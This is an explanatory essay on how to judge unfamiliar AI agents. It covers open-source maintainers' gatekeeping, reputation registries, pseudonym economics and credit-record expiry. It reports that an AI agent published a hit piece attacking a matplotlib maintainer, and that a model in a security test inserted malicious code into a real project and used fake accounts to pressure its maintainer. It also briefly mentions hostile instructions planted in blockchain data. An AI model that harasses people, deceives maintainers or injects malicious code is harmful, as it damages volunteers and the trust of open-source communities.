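### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh describes the incident in his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue", and Shambaugh closed it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

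Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, to limit its volunteers' work, and it reserves such tasks for beginners so that they can learn and join the community. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than making it would have taken, and that effort would be wasted on an agent that might not return. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code, so they would not have merged it from a person either.

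About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute that included quotations Shambaugh had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, write a blog and answer comments without asking first. The operator denied ordering or reading the attack, but had left the agent running for six days after it appeared. The agent had been instructed to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance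 that it acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person had pretended to be an agent.

The agent published an apology but left the attack online. Between sessions it kept only what it had saved in files, but people remembered what it had done and the public record remained. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve its account as evidence. The account then became inactive. Because the operator remained anonymous, much of the damage to trust may fall on other people's agents.

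A more serious case followed in July, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which had internet access and was running with some safety filters switched off, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a human maintainer refused the code, and investigators found no resulting harm outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports on simulated repetitions of the test. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Researchers can restart a simulation, but the project's maintainers had dealt with real deception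 and may be warier of the next stranger.

### Judging the work itself

Some AI contributions have become much better. In April, about three months after curl stopped paying for security reports, Stenberg said that AI-assisted reports were now "really good", according to Pipeline Mag. In May he announced that Mythos had found a vulnerability in curl.

The same article cites GitHub figures for September, when developers merged about 90 per cent of pull requests involving agents within two weeks, compared with 86 per cent of others. Many of those agents may have been working for the projects' own teams, so the figures are weak evidence of how maintainers treat an unknown agent.

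Kubernetes lets anyone submit a change if they can test, explain and defend it, so careful contributors benefit from good work. Schmalbach thinks this rule is reasonable, but notes that any added effort can discourage newcomers, who sometimes send rough work while they learn. He therefore prefers limits that let a beginner submit one change but stop someone from submitting many.

Other projects ask for proof of testing. A bot at refined-github, a browser extension, closes requests that lack it. If a request looks AI-generated, the bot may ask the contributor for a screenshot or video. A bot at Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, invites contributors to resubmit if it has closed their request by mistake.

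Vercel, a software company, uses a team of agents to handle a backlog of almost 800 pull requests and more than 1,000 reported issues in its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. According to MacManus, agents in such systems typically sort requests, reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them, and then a person decides whether to merge the result.

Software can check for some faults without knowing who sent the code, and Raskin and colleagues suggest building tools to do so. Failed builds, missing tests, duplicates and attempts to take over a task assigned to someone else account for 200 of the 1,161 reasons maintainers gave, or about a sixth. Software would have more trouble judging whether a change is pointless or makes no sense, a reason maintainers gave 214 times, because that requires knowing the project. Automatic checks could save some work, but maintainers would still have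 to read many requests from people they do not know.

Judging by sender can also make maintainers too trusting. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the new limits reduce the volume of poor submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. In two major attacks, the malicious code came from accounts that people already trusted.

In the first, which came to light in 2024, a contributor to the compression tool xz did useful work for about two years and became a maintainer before adding a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that run the software. This resembles the seller who builds an honest record in order to cheat later. In the second, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole developers' login details and used their accounts to publish infected software. A developer's good record was no protection there, because the developer was no longer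 the only one using the account. Chiang therefore calls for more capacity to review code and tighter control over what each account may do, including those of established maintainers.

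## Reputation records and identities for AI agents

When an unfamiliar agent sends code to an open-source project, the maintainers usually can't look up how it behaved elsewhere. Several groups are now building shared records that would make this possible. Each design determines what a record is about, who can add to it and how long an entry counts. Depending on those choices, one mistake might count against an agent at firms it has never dealt with, or stop mattering within weeks.

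### What "this agent" means

A supplier that reports late payment by "this agent" has to decide what the report is about. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four things that an identity can describe. The last two columns show what their distinctions imply for a record:

| Record attached to | What it is | If the operator changes the model | If the operator starts more copies |
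|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | The new model has no record | All copies share one record, including those of other operators |
| Configured agent | A deployment with its own instructions, tools and credentials | The record continues, though behaviour may change | Copies with the same configuration share one record |
| Running process | One execution on one machine | The record ends with the process | Each copy starts with no record |
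| Principal | The person or organization that authorized the agent | The record continues | All copies add to one record |

Suppose a fault makes a model pay late in one deal out of 100, and 500 copies make ten deals each. If each copy has its own record, about 90 per cent of the records will show no late payments. A shared record would show about 50 late payments in 5,000 deals, which is enough to notice. But if everyone who uses the model shares one record, careful operators would also take the blame for the results of other operators' poor instructions.

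*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends linking the operator, model version, payment account, permitted tasks and past behaviour in one identity. A counterpart could then see that the operator is the same but the model has changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to announce material changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, so that deployers renew the agent's credentials. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) treats the model as a replaceable part of an agent and allows an authorized update to create a new version of the agent's identity.

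It is harder to decide how much of the old record a new version should inherit. An operator can erase a bad record by releasing an update if the new version inherits none of it, but passing on the whole record may lead customers to trust an untested model because of its predecessor's work.

### A score that fades in days

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm et al., 2026) presents Cairn, a service on which agents rate tools, data sources and each other. An agent looks up a counterpart before dealing with it and submits a rating afterwards. Each rating has a score s, from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless, and a weight w, which is 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection alone. The rater can add the task, its reasons, measurements and the kinds of failure it saw. Others can read this evidence, which is the rater's own account.

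Cairn calculates the published score as follows:

1. Every counterpart starts with α = 1 and β = 1, as if it had one success and one failure.
2. Whatever α and β have gained above 1 halves every three days.
3. A new rating adds w · s to α and w · (1 − s) to β.
4. The average rating is μ = α/(α + β). The amount of evidence is n = α + β − 2, and the confidence is c = n/(n + 3).
5. The published score is c · μ + (1 − c) · ½.

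A single rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458, so one liar or one accident can't ruin it. Ten ratings have much more effect, but it doesn't last. The table assumes that all ten arrive together and no others follow:

| Days since the ratings | Score after ten perfect ratings | Score after ten ratings of 0 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
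| 9 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

By default, Cairn recommends only counterparts with a confidence of at least 0.3, so even the agent with perfect ratings drops out of its recommendations by day nine.

An operator of such a service could choose a longer half-life. With half-life h, a rating t days old counts 2^(−t/h) times as much as a new one. If h is 30 days, a failure's weight halves three times in 90 days, to one eighth. In Cairn's formula, a single failure would then lower a new agent's score by 0.042 at first and by about 0.001 after 90 days.

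This kind of fading is lenient towards repeat offenders. With a 30-day half-life, ten simultaneous failures take about 100 days to fade to the weight of one new failure. A thousand failures take about 300 days, only three times as long.

### Lying, collusion and agents nobody tries

Chard and colleagues tested the score in simulations where agents chose partners, saw whether they succeeded and rated them, sometimes dishonestly. For agents that failed some of the time, the final scores were within 0.017 of their true success rates on average. Agents that worked well at first and then always failed were harder to catch, but Cairn detected 95 per cent of them before the simulation ended. Their bad ratings then faded, so other agents tried them again and suffered new failures before Cairn detected them again.

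Detection depended heavily on how agents chose partners. Chard and colleagues measured it by F1, which is 1 if a system finds every liar and accuses nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they dealt only with partners that had a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, because agents stopped dealing with suspects and so didn't collect the evidence against them. Such a filter would also exclude every newcomer, whose confidence is zero.

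Slander did little harm while the slanderers were a minority. As they approached half of all agents, the system began to condemn nearly every honest agent. It also stopped detecting groups of colluding agents once the colluders were no longer a minority. An operator that can register agents cheaply may have little trouble creating a majority. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that such Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many false identities, remain a fundamental threat.

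Tools with mostly negative ratings were also harder to find in Cairn's real records, which covered 218 tools and data sources. Given only a task description, Cairn's search listed the tool that an agent had actually used among the first five results 65 per cent of the time. The figure was 34 per cent for tools with mostly negative ratings and 72 per cent for the others. An agent therefore can't assume that a tool is safe because the search results show no warning.

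In a larger trial, a language model rated three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. About 73 per cent of the agents had an average rating above 0.65, and 10 per cent had one below 0.35. These ratings were almost unrelated to the upvotes the agents had received. A second model gave similar ratings, so the ratings are consistent, but they don't show that an agent that writes sensible comments will also deliver what a customer has paid for.

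### Ratings on a blockchain

Cairn's operator could delete an entry or change the half-life. Nobody can do that with ERC-8004, a draft standard for records on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, propose three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services.
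- The Reputation Registry stores ratings from clients.
- The Validation Registry stores the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

An agent's owner can transfer its identity to someone else. The ratings stay with the agent's number, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation without earning it.

The first two registries went live in early 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined their use on three blockchains up to 13 May:

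| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
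| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same original source of money. This is indirect evidence, since unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place. But many of the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks automated.

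Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate the agent, without proving they ever dealt with it. In an earlier draft, the agent had to authorize each client's feedback when it accepted a task. That rule would have prevented strangers from rating the agent, but an agent could have withheld authorization from a client who seemed likely to complain.

The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating and averages the results. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, proof of payment, medians instead of averages, and a cap on the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds.

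### What nobody can erase

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* presents permanent records as an advantage because nobody can tamper with the history by deleting its links and digital fingerprints. A client can withdraw a rating, but the registry only marks it as withdrawn and keeps it visible. If a client makes a false accusation and then loses interest, the agent can post a reply but can't remove the accusation. The reasons for a rating are in a separate file, so if the file's host stops storing it, a low score may remain without its explanation.

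Permanent text can also be dangerous for agents to read. In the online discussion *ERC-8004*, a developer warns that hostile instructions planted in blockchain data can affect every agent that reads them for as long as the blockchain exists.

Readers of a reputation record can still give older ratings less weight, for example by applying a half-life. But an agent can't make every reader do so, and the supplier it needs most may discount old ratings the least.

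These permanent records are also easy to escape. According to the forum post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, the same agent registered on three blockchains has three unconnected scores. An operator with a bad score on one blockchain can register again and start with no score.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

An agent can give itself a fresh start by taking a new name. Under Cairn's scoring, an agent with ten ratings of 0 has a score of 0.18, but it would immediately have 0.5 if it took a new name. As long as names are free, no record can make an offender worse off than a newcomer.

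*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large group of players who meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. In every round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see what each name has done before, but any player can change names for free.

If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had misbehaved in the previous round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. If players could change names freely, one could defect, take a new name and meet trusting partners again. To prevent this, established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues".

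The necessary dues follow from the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, and established players defect against newcomers with probability q.

1. A player who defects against a cooperating partner gains 1 now.
2. With probability 0.9 the player is still there in the next round, under a new name.
3. As a newcomer, it then meets an established player 90 per cent of the time, and with probability q it gets 0 instead of 2.
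4. Under its old name with a clean record, it would have met a newcomer 10 per cent of the time, and with probability q it would have got 3 instead of 2.
5. The new name therefore costs 0.9 · (0.9 · 2q + 0.1 · q) = 1.71q. This must be at least 1, so q must be at least about 58 per cent.

If a fraction a of the players leaves each round, the average payoff falls by a/(2 − a), or about 0.05 per round in this example. That is 5 per cent of what cooperation adds for the group, but the loss falls on newcomers, including those who have never used another name. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do substantially better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. Trusting newcomers until somebody misbehaves would soon fail, because in a large group somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

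An entry fee for each name would also discourage name changes. But a fee high enough to deter rich players would keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person only one name per community. With a cryptographic method called a blind signature, the intermediary can certify the name without learning what it is. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's weights can run any number of copies, so for AI agents, such a name would have to belong to the person or firm behind them.

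### When a good name is worth spending

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows that a good reputation can tempt an agent to cheat. Customers entrust more money to an agent with a longer and better record. This raises its future income from honest work, but also the amount it can steal before starting again under another name.

For example, suppose an agent handles $10,000 per round, earns a 2 per cent fee and could steal half the money. A new identity costs $100. With a discount factor of 0.95, honest work is worth 200/(1 − 0.95) = $4,000, ignoring the cost of doing the work well. Stealing brings in $4,900 after the cost of a new identity, so it is more profitable even if nobody hires the agent again. If customers entrusted the agent with twice as much, the fees and the possible theft would both double, while a new identity would still cost $100.

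Gatta and colleagues therefore consider a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. A deposit of 20 per cent of the money it handles would reduce the gain from stealing to $2,900. The agent would then stay honest as long as its business under a new name would initially be worth less than about $1,160. But honest agents must also tie up money in deposits, which can weaken their incentive to do good work.

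### Dealing with an agent that shows no identity

A business may not know whether it is dealing with an agent at all. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and companies, notes that some agents sign their requests, while others work through a customer's own browser and look just like the customer. He recommends three checks before any action with serious consequences:

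1. The business verifies the digital signature of whoever runs the agent.
2. It checks that the customer's permission covers this exact action and is still valid.
3. It applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a request that the customer confirm anything unusual or irreversible.

If the request passes, the business carries it out and sends the customer a receipt, so the customer can challenge or undo what the agent did. If the agent shows no identity, the limits, receipts and undo steps are the only protection.

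These measures need no record of the agent's past, because they limit the harm a single mistake can do. In learning theory terms, they make the environment more recoverable. For example, if a hotel lets customers cancel a booking within a day, an agent's wrong booking causes only a small loss. Cancelling doesn't erase the hotel's memory of the booking, but a hotel that has lost nothing has less reason to refuse the next one. A cap on each request offers less protection if one operator can send thousands of requests under different names.

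Better ways of tracing agents to their operators may also help. According to Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service project for this purpose on 10 November 2026. Lopez says it would not help with an agent that had escaped its owner's control, though he knows of no documented case of this happening.

### When credit reports forget

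Lenders have kept shared records of people's failures for much longer, and US law limits how long entries can stay in those records. According to Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy from a person's report after ten years and other negative entries after seven. The law does not apply to information that lenders keep themselves, so a bank that lost money in a customer's bankruptcy may apparently still refuse that customer 12 years later.

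Musto used credit reports to measure what happens when a bankruptcy entry disappears after ten years. The law fixes the date, so the removal doesn't reflect any change in the person's circumstances. He compared people whose entry disappeared with past bankrupts whose entry remained. The effect was largest for people who already had fairly good credit scores. On average, they overtook another 19 per cent of the population and gained $1,800 in credit card limits. But over the next few years, people who lost their entry had lower scores and more missed payments than their original scores had predicted, so the old bankruptcies had still been useful to lenders.

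Whether removing bankruptcy entries is worth this loss depends on whose welfare is given priority. In *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022) estimate that removing them substantially helps past bankrupts but modestly lowers total welfare. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* found that people borrowed more after the removal but were no more likely to find work or raise their earnings.

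Removing bad records may also hurt people who never had one. In 2017, US credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from their reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that, among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from groups where the records had been common. Lenders could probably no longer tell these people from others in their group whose records had been removed, much as maintainers can't tell careful contributors from careless ones.

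In 2015, the economists Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi examined when it is efficient to erase a default from a borrower's record. In their model, entrepreneurs repeatedly need loans and can reduce the risk of failure by working harder. Erasing defaults weakens their reason to avoid the first one, but after a default, a clean record gives them a good name to protect again, so they work harder. Erasing some defaults is best if entrepreneurs are patient enough and careless work doesn't waste too much. This requires a law, because each lender would rather keep the information.

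### How long should an agent's record last?

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes "negative credentials", cryptographic proofs of misbehaviour that stay with an agent. The best argument for such long records is that serious faults may be rare. If an agent gets ten ratings a day, a three-day half-life leaves Cairn with the equivalent of only about 43 ratings. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 deals appears about every 100 days, and its effect on the score has almost vanished two weeks later. Even a 30-day half-life leaves the equivalent of only about 430 ratings.

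Letting a record expire makes more sense when it no longer describes the agent. A borrower is still the same person ten years after a bankruptcy, but a developer may replace an agent's model several times in one year. Expiry also limits the damage from false ratings and gives offenders a reason to behave well again, since they can regain a good name. In the repeated games between language models, a long list of past rounds could make it pointless for an agent to make amends.

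How long a record should last also depends on the quality of the evidence. A court confirms a bankruptcy, but almost none of the ratings on ERC-8004 come with proof that a deal took place. So it seems reasonable to let ordinary ratings fade within weeks or months and to keep proven fraud on record for years. The fraud record should be attached to the operator, who could otherwise escape it by updating the model or registering the agent again.
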